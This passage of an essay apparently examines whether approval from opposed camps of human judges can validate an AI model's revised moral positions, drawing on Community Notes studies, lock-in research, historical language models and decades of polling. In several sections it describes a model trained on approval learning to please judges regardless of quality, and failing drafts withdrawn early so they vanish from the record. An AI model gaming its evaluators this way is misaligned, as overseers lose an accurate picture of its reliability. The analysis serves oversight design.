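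Part of the gain may come from noise in the scores. The best of several noisy scores will usually beat the first, even if no version is better than another. X also replaces poorly rated notes more readily than well-rated ones, so a version that scored low by bad luck gets another try. Versions with low scores gained the most, which De and colleagues attribute to their having more room to improve, but the same pattern would appear if some of those low scores were bad luck that didn't repeat. A moral revision loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft would show the same kind of apparent progress.

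Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% came back to rate the fifth. When a different audience scores each version on its own, a change in the audience can look like a change in quality. The cross-camp test avoids this because every judge compares the old text with the new one, so the organiser can replace the whole panel between rounds.

Grok's revisions incorporated 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised sources but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal value. This may be right for fact-checks. In a loop that revises moral positions, however, remarks such as "the question itself frightens her" are the most important input, and a system built like this one would discard nearly all of them.

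The next step is to train a model directly on cross-camp approval. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), by academics and members of the Community Notes team, proposes this under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A second model would learn to predict how different types of rater would rate a note. Software would use these predictions to calculate the note's likely bridging score, which the note-writing model would receive as its reward.

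They warn that a writer with this reward may become good at notes that sound neutral and well researched but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or may settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Their safeguards include leaving every published rating to people, rewarding the writer for trying new approaches as well as for high scores, and having AI systems argue for and against a note in front of the raters. Rewarding new approaches would not suit a revision loop, because a moral position should not be rewarded for being new.

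Training on approval also changes what a record of passes proves. The 5% false-pass rate in the example applies to everything the model drafts. Suppose it drafts 2,000 revisions and a filter predicts the panel's votes perfectly. The filter submits only the 275 that will pass, of which 75 are bad. Each pass is exactly as reliable as before, but the organiser sees a perfect record, which now contains 75 false passes instead of a handful. He therefore has to count drafts as well as submissions, and limit them. He should also forbid withdrawing a losing revision early, because that would erase the failure from the record. Early withdrawal makes sense on X, where the AI writer can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it seems to be failing.

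Once training on the judges' votes changes the model's drafts, a pass is weaker evidence that a revision is good. The model learns which features please both camps and produces them whether or not they improve the revision. Keeping some judges' votes out of the training data reveals part of the problem. If revisions pass 60% of the time with people whose votes trained the model and 35% with new people from the same camps, the model has adapted to individuals. But new judges from the same camps share those camps' tastes, so their votes won't show whether the model is appealing to those tastes. Detecting that requires a division that wasn't used in training, such as religious against secular judges when the model learned from the right-to-know and shielding camps. Small coordinated groups can also sway such systems, which is a reason to select judges at random instead of accepting volunteers.

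### A working schedule

The following schedule deals with most of these problems, for a loop of up to 40 rounds.

1. Before the first round, the organiser stores the starting position as a fixed baseline that nobody may edit. He also sets the largest number of rounds and drafts.
2. In each round he recruits new judges for both camps, and each judge's vote counts only once in the life of the loop.
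3. Before they read any position, he measures the disagreement again, on questions held back from the sorting. If the gap between the camps has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 15, he postpones the vote and looks for a better division. He also records how many of the people he approached belong to neither camp, since that number will grow if the camps are dissolving.
4. The judges compare the revision with the previous position and with the fixed baseline, without knowing which is which. It passes only if each camp prefers it to both.
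5. A second panel of new judges repeats the vote before the model adopts the change.
6. A small group of judges from the first round votes every time, but their votes do not count. Comparing them with the new judges shows whether sitting on the panel changes people.
7. After every ten rounds, new judges compare the current position with the fixed baseline and with each position adopted since. If both camps now prefer an earlier one, the model goes back to it. If the preferences form a circle, the organiser reports that the panel cannot rank these positions and stops revising that question.

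With 150 judges in each camp, 40 rounds would take 12,000 people, 6,000 of them from the shielding camp, not counting second votes or reviews. Few organisers could find so many. An organiser who can recruit 3,000 should run perhaps seven or eight rounds, keep the remaining people for second votes and a final review, and choose carefully which revisions deserve a vote. Reusing judges would allow more rounds for the same money, but after a few rounds the judges would be people who had spent months reading the model's arguments.

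## Errors that all the camps share

In 1553, Catholic and Protestant authorities, who were bitterly at odds over doctrine, both condemned Michael Servetus to death. Servetus, a Spanish physician and theologian, had published a book rejecting the doctrine of the Trinity as both churches taught it. The Meeter Center's timeline, *The Servetus Controversy*, gives the dates. Servetus had escaped from prison, so the Catholic Inquisition at Vienne, in France, sentenced him in his absence on 17 June. According to the online library CCEL, his books and an effigy were burned in his place. In August he stopped in Protestant Geneva on his way to Italy. Someone recognised him, and the magistrates imprisoned him at the request of the Protestant reformer John Calvin. The city council condemned him on 26 October, and he died at the stake the next day.

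Suppose a cross-camp test had compared a baseline of banishing people who deny the Trinity with a revision that burned them. Banishment was the heaviest penalty Geneva's law provided for a foreigner like Servetus. The revision would have passed with Catholic and Protestant judges. It would also have passed with Calvin's friends and enemies as the camps, since his political opponents in Geneva also wanted Servetus burned, although Calvin asked for a beheading.

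The two courts shared a source. A Genevan merchant exposed Servetus to the Catholic authorities, and letters that Servetus had written to Calvin became evidence at Vienne. This explains why both courts believed that he had written the book. But both thought that the author should die because Catholics and Protestants had inherited the medieval church's belief that rulers must punish heresy.

Some Christians in the sixteenth century objected to killing heretics, but they were not a majority in either camp. Within months of the execution, Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar in Basel, published a collection of Christian writings against killing heretics, with passages from the church fathers, Erasmus, Luther and Calvin himself. The Meeter Center overstates this when it describes toleration of doctrinal differences as simply not a sixteenth-century concept.

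Asking whom the revision would harm would have caught the error. Neither court included anyone who denied the Trinity, or any Anabaptists, the Protestants who rejected infant baptism and whom both churches persecuted. But the victims of a practice may object only to who is targeted, not to the practice itself. From prison, Servetus petitioned the council to lock up Calvin as well until the case ended in the death of one of them.

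Slavery lasted much longer, and many more camps accepted it. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. The Stoics thought all human beings are equal under natural law but accepted slavery as a legal institution. Seneca, a Stoic, urged masters to treat their slaves humanely and owned slaves himself. Early Christian writers taught that slaves and masters were spiritual equals, and Augustine traced slavery to sin, yet nearly all of them tolerated it. Jewish and Islamic law regulated it.

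These schools accepted slavery for incompatible reasons, which would normally make their agreement more convincing. Here, though, the verdict probably came before the reasons. Every school existed in an economy that used slaves, and the people who wrote the arguments were mostly free. Including slaves among the judges would have helped more than adding judges from another country, because most large societies had slavery too. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who preached against owning human beings around 380, would have been outvoted in his own camp.

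### Why opposed camps make the same mistake

**Shared interests.** Opposed camps can share an interest that conflicts with the interests of those not on the panel, such as animals, foreigners and people not yet born. Suppose the hospital's model proposes giving antibiotics to any patient who asks. The right-to-know camp may like this because it respects patients' wishes, and the shielding camp because it comforts families. Most of the harm would fall on later patients, who would face more resistant bacteria.

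In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one person over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and a majority would save ten pigs over one person. This doesn't prove the adults wrong, but if they are, dividing an adult panel by politics or religion probably won't reveal it.

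**Shared psychology.** Other errors come from habits of mind that nearly everyone has, and some of these errors can be demonstrated without knowing the right moral answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% preferred the gamble.

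A 2014 replication with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples found the same effect, but about half as large. A model could therefore move the panel from the gamble to the certain programme and back by changing the wording, and win a majority each time. At least one of the passes would be false, as in the circle of approved revisions described earlier.

Opposed camps can share an error because they live in the same period. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. With 4% approval overall, a group in which most people approved could have made up at most 8% of the population. Two large camps in 1958, whatever else they disagreed about, would therefore both have preferred an AI revised to advise an interracial couple to separate. Black Americans probably came closest to being a camp that would have objected. When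 Gallup reported their answers separately a decade later, a majority approved, compared with about one in six white Americans.

**Shared sources.** Camps can also pick up the same error from a shared source, such as a misleading newspaper that both read. Many people now consult the same few AI systems, and these systems learn partly from the people who consult them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls the possible result lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and the alternatives fade.

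Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making independent, slightly noisy observations. The AI combines everybody's current belief into one and reports it back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from the result. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The outcome depends on

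(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, everyone becomes confident of something false, even though correct observations keep coming in. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. That example may overstate the risk, because people probably give less weight to each voice as the crowd grows. In the model, people also never talk to one another and never notice that the AI is repeating them.

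Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions from an online debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On one topic, whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, the opinions began in two opposed clusters. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from a starting average of about 0.5. Opinions on the other three topics also ended near one extreme. Real people would probably be harder to move, since they are not all copies of the same model.

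The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers picked out the concepts in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those concepts were. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

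Other measures gave less consistent results. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence early-stage. The study also measured which ideas people raise, so it can't show whether opposed camps now give the same answers.

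*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that if people in both camps consult the same system before making important decisions, their choices will be correlated in ways that don't reflect what they would otherwise want. The camps may still look opposed on the sorting questions. A daughter in the right-to-know camp and a son in the shielding camp may disagree about most things and still repeat the same chatbot's claim that patients over 80 find questions about their prognosis confusing.

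### Agreement across sixty societies

The usual remedy for errors that come from a shared culture is to recruit judges from many cultures. The most encouraging evidence that they would agree about something comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was a report from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could win admiration as a sign of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours were judged good in most of the societies, and none was judged good in only one region.

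The study has gaps that matter for a moral panel. If a society's ethnographer didn't mention bravery, that counts as missing evidence, not as disagreement. The results also don't show which duty takes priority when two conflict, as a patient's claim and her family's do in the hospital case. One of the seven duties is deference to superiors, so a revision advising patients to trust the doctor and stop asking questions might appeal to judges everywhere, but that wouldn't make it good advice.

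Evolution may explain why the agreement is so broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Philip Kitcher's account, in which early humans lived in small groups that competed for scarce resources. A group was in danger when its members ignored one another's wishes, which Kitcher calls an altruism failure. Groups whose members could follow a rule such as "give weight to what the other person wants" cooperated better and survived more often, and later societies built more complicated rules on this ability. These failures occur between members of the same group, so if the account is roughly right, we should expect people everywhere to agree most firmly about duties to their own side and to overlook much of what they owe to outsiders.

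In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street uses this kind of explanation to argue against moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks. Street argues that natural selection has deeply shaped human values. Our ancestors left more descendants if they cared about their children and returned favours, so we tend to think these things are good. A realist then has to explain how this influence relates to the moral truth.

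One option is that evolution has shaped our moral judgments in ways unrelated to the truth, so we could be right only by luck. Street compares this to letting the wind carry a boat and hoping to land in Bermuda. The other option is that evolution favoured people who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because there is a simpler explanation: parents who valued their children raised more of them, whether or not children are objectively valuable. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, since we can only examine one value in the light of others, and evolution has shaped those too.

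Some realists reply that evolution could have led us toward the truth without our perceiving it. David Enoch (2010), for example, argues that survival is usually at least somewhat good. If so, a process that selects for survival will tend to produce creatures with some correct values. But evolution would have taught us to believe this claim about survival whether or not it was true. The reply also works better for some values than others. It might vindicate the belief that parents should feed their children, but hardly the belief that strangers' children matter less.

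Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values also serves as a reply to Street. He argues that evolution should have left us loyal to our own tribe and suspicious of others, so it can't fully explain a shift toward equal treatment of strangers. He thinks some of our beliefs come from seeing what is right. Street could agree that evolution isn't the whole explanation without accepting that we see what is right, since copying and growing wealth might also explain the shift.

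An organiser can learn something from this dispute without settling whether Street is right. If evolution would lead people to approve a revision whether or not it is good, their approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and adding camps from 60 societies won't raise it much. "The family comes first" is probably a case of this kind. Agreement between opposed camps is stronger evidence when the revision goes against the shared tendency, as it would if it told the hospital to spend as much effort on a foreign patient without visitors as on a local one with a large family. This resembles the newspaper that endorses a candidate from the other side, except that here all the camps share the same tendency.

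Street's own view also leaves room for shared errors. She thinks moral truths depend on what people value, so a person's judgment can be mistaken if it conflicts with their other values. Castellio argued against Calvin partly in this way, by quoting Calvin's earlier words.

### How the test steers a loop toward shared errors

The cross-camp test is better at removing some errors than others, and over many rounds this changes where the model ends up. In the earlier invented example with a shared error, a quarter of proposed revisions are good, 15% are bad and flatter the shared error, and the remaining 60% are bad in other ways, mostly by drifting toward one camp. In 40 rounds, a loop would on average produce:

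| Revisions | Proposed | Pass both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 4.0 |
| Bad, flattering the shared error | 6 | 4.9 |
| Bad in other ways | 24 | 1.2 |

A model that adopted every revision it proposed would take 24 steps of drift toward one camp or another, and the test would prevent nearly all of them. But the test would stop only about one of the six steps toward the error the camps share. About 20% of bad revisions would pass, and four in five of those would move the model toward the shared error. The test would also reject six of the ten good revisions, so the model would take more steps toward the shared error than improvements. Without the test, it would make ten improvements and take six steps toward the shared error.

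Shared errors are also more likely to build up over successive revisions, because revisions that reinforce them all go the same way and no camp objects. When a mistake favours the right-to-know camp, a later one that favours the shielding camp may partly cancel it, and the camps have a good chance of voting down a revision that goes too far in either direction. But suppose all the camps give too little weight to the wishes of the very old. The model first proposes "ask the patient, or her children if she is over 80". A later revision lowers the age to 75, another drops the requirement to tell the patient that her children have decided, and each looks reasonable to people who already accept the one before.

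Training the model on the panel's votes makes this worse. Suppose that after each batch of votes, training makes each type of revision more common in proportion to how often it passes:

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions that pass | 25% | 56% | 68% |
| Share of passes that flatter the shared error | 48% | 70% | 83% |
| Share of passes that are good | 40% | 29% | 17% |

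The pass rate nearly triples, while the share of passing revisions that are good falls by more than half. Real training wouldn't follow such a simple rule, but any method that rewards approval will favour the revisions both camps approve most readily.

All this depends on how widely people share the error. I have assumed that each camp approves 90% of the revisions that flatter it. If each approved only half, about 1.5 of the six would pass in 40 rounds instead of 4.9. The drift also has a limit, because a model that already ignores the wishes of the very old can't go much further in that direction. But a panel's approval doesn't show when the limit is near, because it depends only on whether the model has moved the way both camps like, not on how far it has moved from the truth.

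### Asking who bears the cost

The easiest check is done before the vote. For each revision, the organiser lists the people who would be worse off than under the baseline and checks whether any are on the panel. For the revision "ask the patient, or her children if she is over 80", the list begins with patients over 80. A panel recruited through an online platform will contain few people over 80 and hardly any who are ill, so the organiser would have to interview people in care homes and on hospital wards, and treat them as a third camp.

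Suppose this camp approves 80% of good revisions, half of the bad ones that don't concern its members, and only 10% of those that fit the shared error. Of the 503 revisions that passed the first two camps, 200 were good, 243 fit the shared error, and 60 were bad in other ways. The third camp approves 160, 24 and 30 of these, respectively, which raises the chance that a passing revision is good from 40% to 75%. In the earlier example, adding a much stricter camp that shared the error lowered that chance to 31%. So adding a fairly lenient camp that doesn't share an error can improve the test more than adding a strict one that does.

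The organiser shouldn't give a veto to everyone who loses by a revision. Slave owners lost a great deal by abolition, and people who sell fake medicine lose by a ban on it, but both groups were already represented, or could be, so their objections would show up in an ordinary vote. The extra vote matters when the losers are absent and the panel stands to gain at their expense. If the panel would lose and absent people would benefit, there is much less reason to suspect a shared interest.

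Some absent parties, such as future patients or laboratory animals, can't vote. An organiser can appoint an advocate for them, but this person probably grew up with the same assumptions as the judges and can't ask the patients or animals whether the argument represents them. Appointing two advocates who work separately would at least show how much of the case depends on one person's opinions.

But a panel may notice a harm and still give it no weight. Everyone in Geneva knew that Servetus would suffer if he was burned for heresy, but they thought he deserved it. An organiser can ask the panel why the harm to the absent party is acceptable, and then ask some of the people who would suffer it whether the reason is true. If the panel's reason is that women over 80 don't want to know, for example, he can ask them.

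### Judges who lack the common cause

When the suspected cause of a shared error isn't an interest, the organiser needs judges whom that cause hasn't affected. He can recruit abroad if the cause is a national habit. But if it is a habit of thought that nearly everybody has, there may be nobody to recruit, and he has to change the question instead, for instance by describing the policy once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of deaths.

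For opinions that spread through chatbots, he could look for judges who don't use chatbots, though this gets harder every year. Non-users may differ from users in age and education, and they pick up the same opinions from relatives and from articles written with a chatbot's help. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that collecting fresh human data can't restore independence, because doing so assumes that there are still people whom AI hasn't influenced. Old surveys are a partial substitute. They show whether the camps stood further apart before chatbots, but they don't measure what people think of a revision that the model wrote this year.

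Judges from an earlier century would be free of every later influence, and researchers have tried to build them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two modern Llama 3 models further on that century's texts, producing 18 historical models. They then asked the models roughly 5,000 questions and scored the answers on 19 dimensions of value, such as loyalty to one's group, avoiding harm and views of nature.

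The further apart two models' centuries were, the more their views of the world generally differed, but their basic moral concerns remained very similar throughout. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable. It is at least as likely that modern values survived the extra training, since every model began as Llama 3, which had already read much of the modern internet. The researchers also had another modern model clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. Asked how God relates to the king, the thirteenth-century model answers that in many monarchies the king is often considered to be appointed by God. A medieval author would hardly have put it that way. The researchers acknowledge that the models reflect historical values only to a limited extent, and that almost all the texts are in English.

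They also tried to predict where moral opinion was going by extending past changes in the models' preferences into the next century. Such a prediction could be used to judge current views by future ones. With one common training method, the best version scored 29.5 out of 45, compared with 23.3 for keeping up with current opinion. With another, the best version scored 31.3, compared with 31.7 for keeping up. They describe these results as exploratory. The score measures closeness to the values of later centuries, up to our own, so it can't reveal an error that our century makes.

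Later work has tried to exclude modern ideas entirely. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that asking a modern model to write like someone from the past gives unconvincing results. Extra training on old texts improves the style, but some modern ideas remain. The only guaranteed way to avoid this is to train a model from scratch on old texts alone, as the study did with books published from 1880 to 1914. The computing might have cost an estimated $1,440 at commercial rates, but the model was small, roughly the size of GPT-2.

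Larger historical models followed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. Its overview of other work reports that the Ranke-4B models have four billion parameters and were trained only on texts from before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on nothing later than 1913. Events after the cutoff are increasingly surprising to historical models, while all periods are about equally familiar to a modern model. This is good evidence that historical models lack the later facts. Whether they also lack later values depends on how they were trained to hold a conversation, because modern models supervised that stage for some of them.

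An organiser could show a model trained on historical texts the old and new positions and ask which is better. The model's vote shouldn't count, because most of its objections would come from its own period's errors. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its model, trained on classical Chinese, reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. But if all the living camps approve a revision and the historical models reject it, the camps' own period may be influencing their vote, and the organiser can read the models' reasons. A model trained on texts from before 1913 might object that nobody sits with the dying any more, and a panel might decide that the objection has merit.

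This check can only reveal errors that are newer than the texts. A model trained on books from before 1700 would treat slavery as acceptable, and would probably reproduce most of our attitudes to eating animals. Such a model also represents only the people who wrote, or whose words somebody kept. Slaves left few books. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models of the past, similarly describes the written record as a biased sample, and adds that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. Most copies of Servetus's book were burned and three survive, while Calvin published his defence of the execution within four months. A model trained on sixteenth-century print would therefore draw mainly on Calvin's side of the case.

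### Planting revisions that should fail

The organiser can also mix known bad revisions with the real ones and count how many pass. The planted revisions have to be as well written as the model's own, or judges will reject them for the wrong reason, and he should tell the judges about them afterwards. Without an answer key, though, it is hard to know that a planted revision is bad. He can be sure in cases on which everyone now agrees, such as slavery, but those won't expose an error that all the camps share.

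Some planted revisions avoid this problem because the judges' own answers reveal the error. The organiser can take the disease problem and present the gamble as the revision in one vote and the certain programme as the revision in another, wording each to favour the revision. The two votes should use different judges from the same camps. If both revisions pass, one of the passes is false, whichever programme is better. Repeating this with 20 policies would give the organiser a rate of passes due to wording alone.

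The organiser can also change which group loses the decision. Alongside "ask the patient, or her children if she is over 80", he submits "ask the patient, or his parents if he is under 30", and specifies in both that the patient is alert and understands the situation. If both camps approve the first and reject the second, they need to explain why an alert woman of 82 should lose the decision when an alert man of 28 keeps it. They may have a good reason. For example, older patients might more often have asked their children to decide for them, which the organiser can check. If nobody can give a reason that survives checking, he has probably found a shared error, and people over 80 should join the panel.

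The pass rate of planted bad revisions is informative only about the kinds of revision planted. Suppose a tester is worried about drift toward one camp or the other and plants only revisions that drift in this way. About 5% would pass, and the tester would conclude that good revisions are eight times as likely to pass as bad ones. In the example with a shared error, they are only twice as likely to pass. Even with the right kinds of plant, a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If none of 20 plants passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 60 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

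An organiser with a budget for eight rounds could give each judge one real revision and two or three planted ones in random order, which adds reading time but requires no more judges. People from outside both camps should write some of the planted revisions. Patients, immigrants and members of small religions may know of mistakes the panel makes about them that the organiser is unlikely to think of.

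## Improvements that the test rejects

The cross-camp test can reject good revisions as well as accept bad ones. The Catholics and Protestants who would have approved of burning Servetus would also have rejected a proposal to stop punishing heresy, although Castellio published the case for tolerance within months of the execution. In the invented figures used for the likelihood ratios, the test rejects good revisions more often than it accepts bad ones. Camp A accepts 80% of good revisions and camp B accepts half, so 40% pass both. Of 2,000 revisions, 300 good ones fail and 75 bad ones pass.

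A failure can mean three different things, and they differ a lot as evidence:

| Camp A | Camp B | Good revisions | Bad revisions | Chance that the revision is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 200 | 75 | 73% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 200 | 675 | 23% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 50 | 675 | 7% |

Before the vote, the chance that a revision is good was 25%. If A accepts it and B rejects it, the chance is 23%, so the organiser has learned almost nothing. Allowing for the error that both camps share raises this only to 26%. A revision that only B, the stricter camp, accepts also fails the test, though it is more likely to be good than the average proposal. Only rejection by both camps is substantial evidence against a revision.

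### Why a camp turns down a good change

Sometimes a moral revision takes something away from one camp. For example, under "ask the patient first", an eldest son may lose a say that his family has always given him. The revision can still be an improvement even if he is right about the loss.

A camp may also not yet understand the reasons for a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of moral progress. Some reasons were always available to anyone who thought clearly, such as the reasons against slavery. Others, such as the reasons for freedom of religion, depend on ideas about the state and the individual that nobody living under feudalism could have grasped. A clearer summary may help judges understand the first kind of reason but not the second.

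Other judges may prefer the revision and still vote against it. In Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, people often follow a practice mainly because they think their group expects it, even if they do not value it themselves. A daughter in the shielding camp might privately want doctors to ask, but assume that her community would disapprove. The organiser can make this less likely by keeping each vote secret, even from the judge's family.

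Argument is least likely to persuade a camp whose position gives it power over other people. Elizabeth Anderson calls the effect of such power moral blindness and thinks that better arguments rarely overcome it. She points to British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement, where protest unsettled people's habits of thought enough for them to reconsider. Panel members who read two texts and vote are not exposed to anything like that protest.

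### How long a rejection can last

Opinion polls give a rough idea of the delay. Pollsters ask whether people approve of something, not which of two positions is better, but some polls have been repeated for decades and report results separately for different groups.

Using a poll this way requires first making the moral judgment that the change was an improvement. Few Americans now dispute that judgment about marriage between Black and white people, but many dispute it about same-sex marriage. Gallup (2026) found in May that 32% of adults, and 60% of Republicans, thought the law should not recognise same-sex marriages.

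The year in which acceptance of marriage between Black and white people passes the test depends on how the organiser divides the country into camps. Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007) reports approval by race, and Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) adds figures by region and age. The table gives approval in the most reluctant camp.

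| Camps | Last failure | First pass |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1994 (white, 45%) | 1997 (white, 61%) |
| East, Midwest, South and West | 1991 (South, 33%) | 2002 (South, 59%) |
| Under 50, and 50 or over | 2002 (50 or over, 44%) | 2007 (50 or over, 67%) |

Gallup did not publish figures for every year, so the true dates lie between those in the two columns. Most Black respondents approved in 1968, the first year with separate figures for them. The white camp would therefore have delayed the change by at least 26 years, and probably closer to 29. The Supreme Court struck down the state bans in 1967, about thirty years before a panel divided by race would have agreed.

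The wording of the question also affects when a change passes the test. In a 1965 poll about laws that made interracial marriage a crime, 52% of white people outside the South disapproved of the laws, compared with 24% of white Southerners (Gallup, 2017). Yet in 1968 only 17% of white Americans approved of the marriages themselves. A panel asked whether to stop punishing these couples would have come much closer to passing than one asked whether to approve of them. The result also depends on how undecided judges are counted. In 1994, 45% of white respondents approved, 41% disapproved and the rest had no opinion, so a rule that ignored the undecided would have produced a pass that year.

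Adding foreign judges could not have made approval of interracial marriage pass the test sooner. In 1968, 72% of Americans disapproved of marriage between white and non-white people, compared with 21% of Swedes. A Swedish camp would have shown that the American consensus was local, but because every camp must agree, an added camp can only block a revision that the others accept.

Most Democrats have supported same-sex marriage since 2004, but Republicans reached a majority only in 2021 and 2022, with 55% both times, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025). With the parties as camps, the change would therefore have passed the test in 2021, after a delay of 17 years, and then failed it again in 2023. Republican support fell to 49% that year in Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* (2023), to 46% in *Same-Sex Relations,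 Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024), and to 37% in *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 87% | Pass |
| 2023 | 49% | 84% | Fail |
| 2024 | 46% | 83% | Fail |
| 2025 | 41% | 88% | Fail |
| 2026 | 37% | 87% | Fail |

The change of result in 2023 could be chance. Gallup gives a margin of error of four points for its 2026 sample of 1,001 people, which implies about seven points for a party that makes up 30% of the sample. The fall to 37% is too large to be chance. Gallup notes that the fall came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, so some Republicans may have been following their party. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage can conclude from the same table that the 2021 pass was false and that later panels corrected it.

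If the test had divided the camps by churchgoing, the change would have failed even in the years when support was highest, because support among weekly churchgoers stayed between 40% and 44% from 2018 to 2023.

The later failures would not have reversed the earlier pass. If a model had adopted the change in 2022, recognising the marriages would be its baseline by 2026. Going back would need the support of a majority of Democrats, and only 12% of Democrats say the law should not recognise the marriages. A second model that started from the old position in 2026 could not leave it, because most Republicans would object. The two models would give opposite advice because one had started revising four years earlier.

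Neither series proves that panels always lag behind moral change. The philosopher Anthony Appiah argues that many people thought the slave trade and Chinese footbinding wrong long before either ended, and that shame and honour finally moved them to act. If so, a panel might have approved abolishing both well before any government did.

### Contested subjects on platforms

Platforms that use bridging routinely reject contested material. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, by Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, examines the effects of bridging on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version could raise the quality of the top-ranked sites but could also push down links about controversial topics.

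Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from X. In all 13 countries where they could compare raters with outside measures of political position, the divide between raters that the system had learned matched the country's main political divide, so the system was identifying real political opponents, as its designers intended. X displayed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading, rejected 3%, and left the other 85% undecided.

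They then compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks in four of the countries:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which presumably have no political camp to defend them.

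Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the missing election notes were accurate, so poorer notes may explain some of the shortfall. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a case that poorer notes are unlikely to explain. A rumour claimed that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because the raters could not agree.

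Researchers have proposed several remedies. Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging account for topics, if a platform wants to keep each topic's place in the ranking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd and point out that X sets how much disagreement blocks a note. Andreou and Sirivianos want the model to record more than one line of disagreement, and they report that X expects, according to its documentation, to add dimensions as the data grow. They leave open whether notes that divide raters along a second line ought to appear.

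Professional fact-checkers have no obvious counterpart for moral questions, because the camps would probably disagree about who the experts were. Topic awareness applies better to them. Suppose a loop submits 20 revisions about the model's manner, such as how gently to phrase bad news, and 20 about whether to tell the dying patient at all. If they passed at the rates for scam notes and American election notes respectively, about eight of the first kind would pass but only one or two of the second. The model would become more tactful, but its position on telling the patient would barely change. Training on the votes would then teach it to stop proposing changes on contested subjects.

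An organiser can prevent this by reserving a share of the rounds for each subject and comparing each revision's score only with those of other revisions on the same subject. He should not lower the approval threshold for contested subjects, because if he accepted 40% support in the shielding camp, a revision could pass without the approval that provides most of the evidence.

### Who may veto

A rejection can last for decades, so the choice of which camps can veto a revision matters a great deal. An organiser who treats a pass as evidence that a revision is good can check whether a camp objects to bad revisions more often than to good ones. If it objects to both equally often, its veto blocks good revisions without making a pass more reliable. An organiser who uses the test to make a revision legitimate cannot exclude people for being poor judges, because the hospital's policy still binds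 them.

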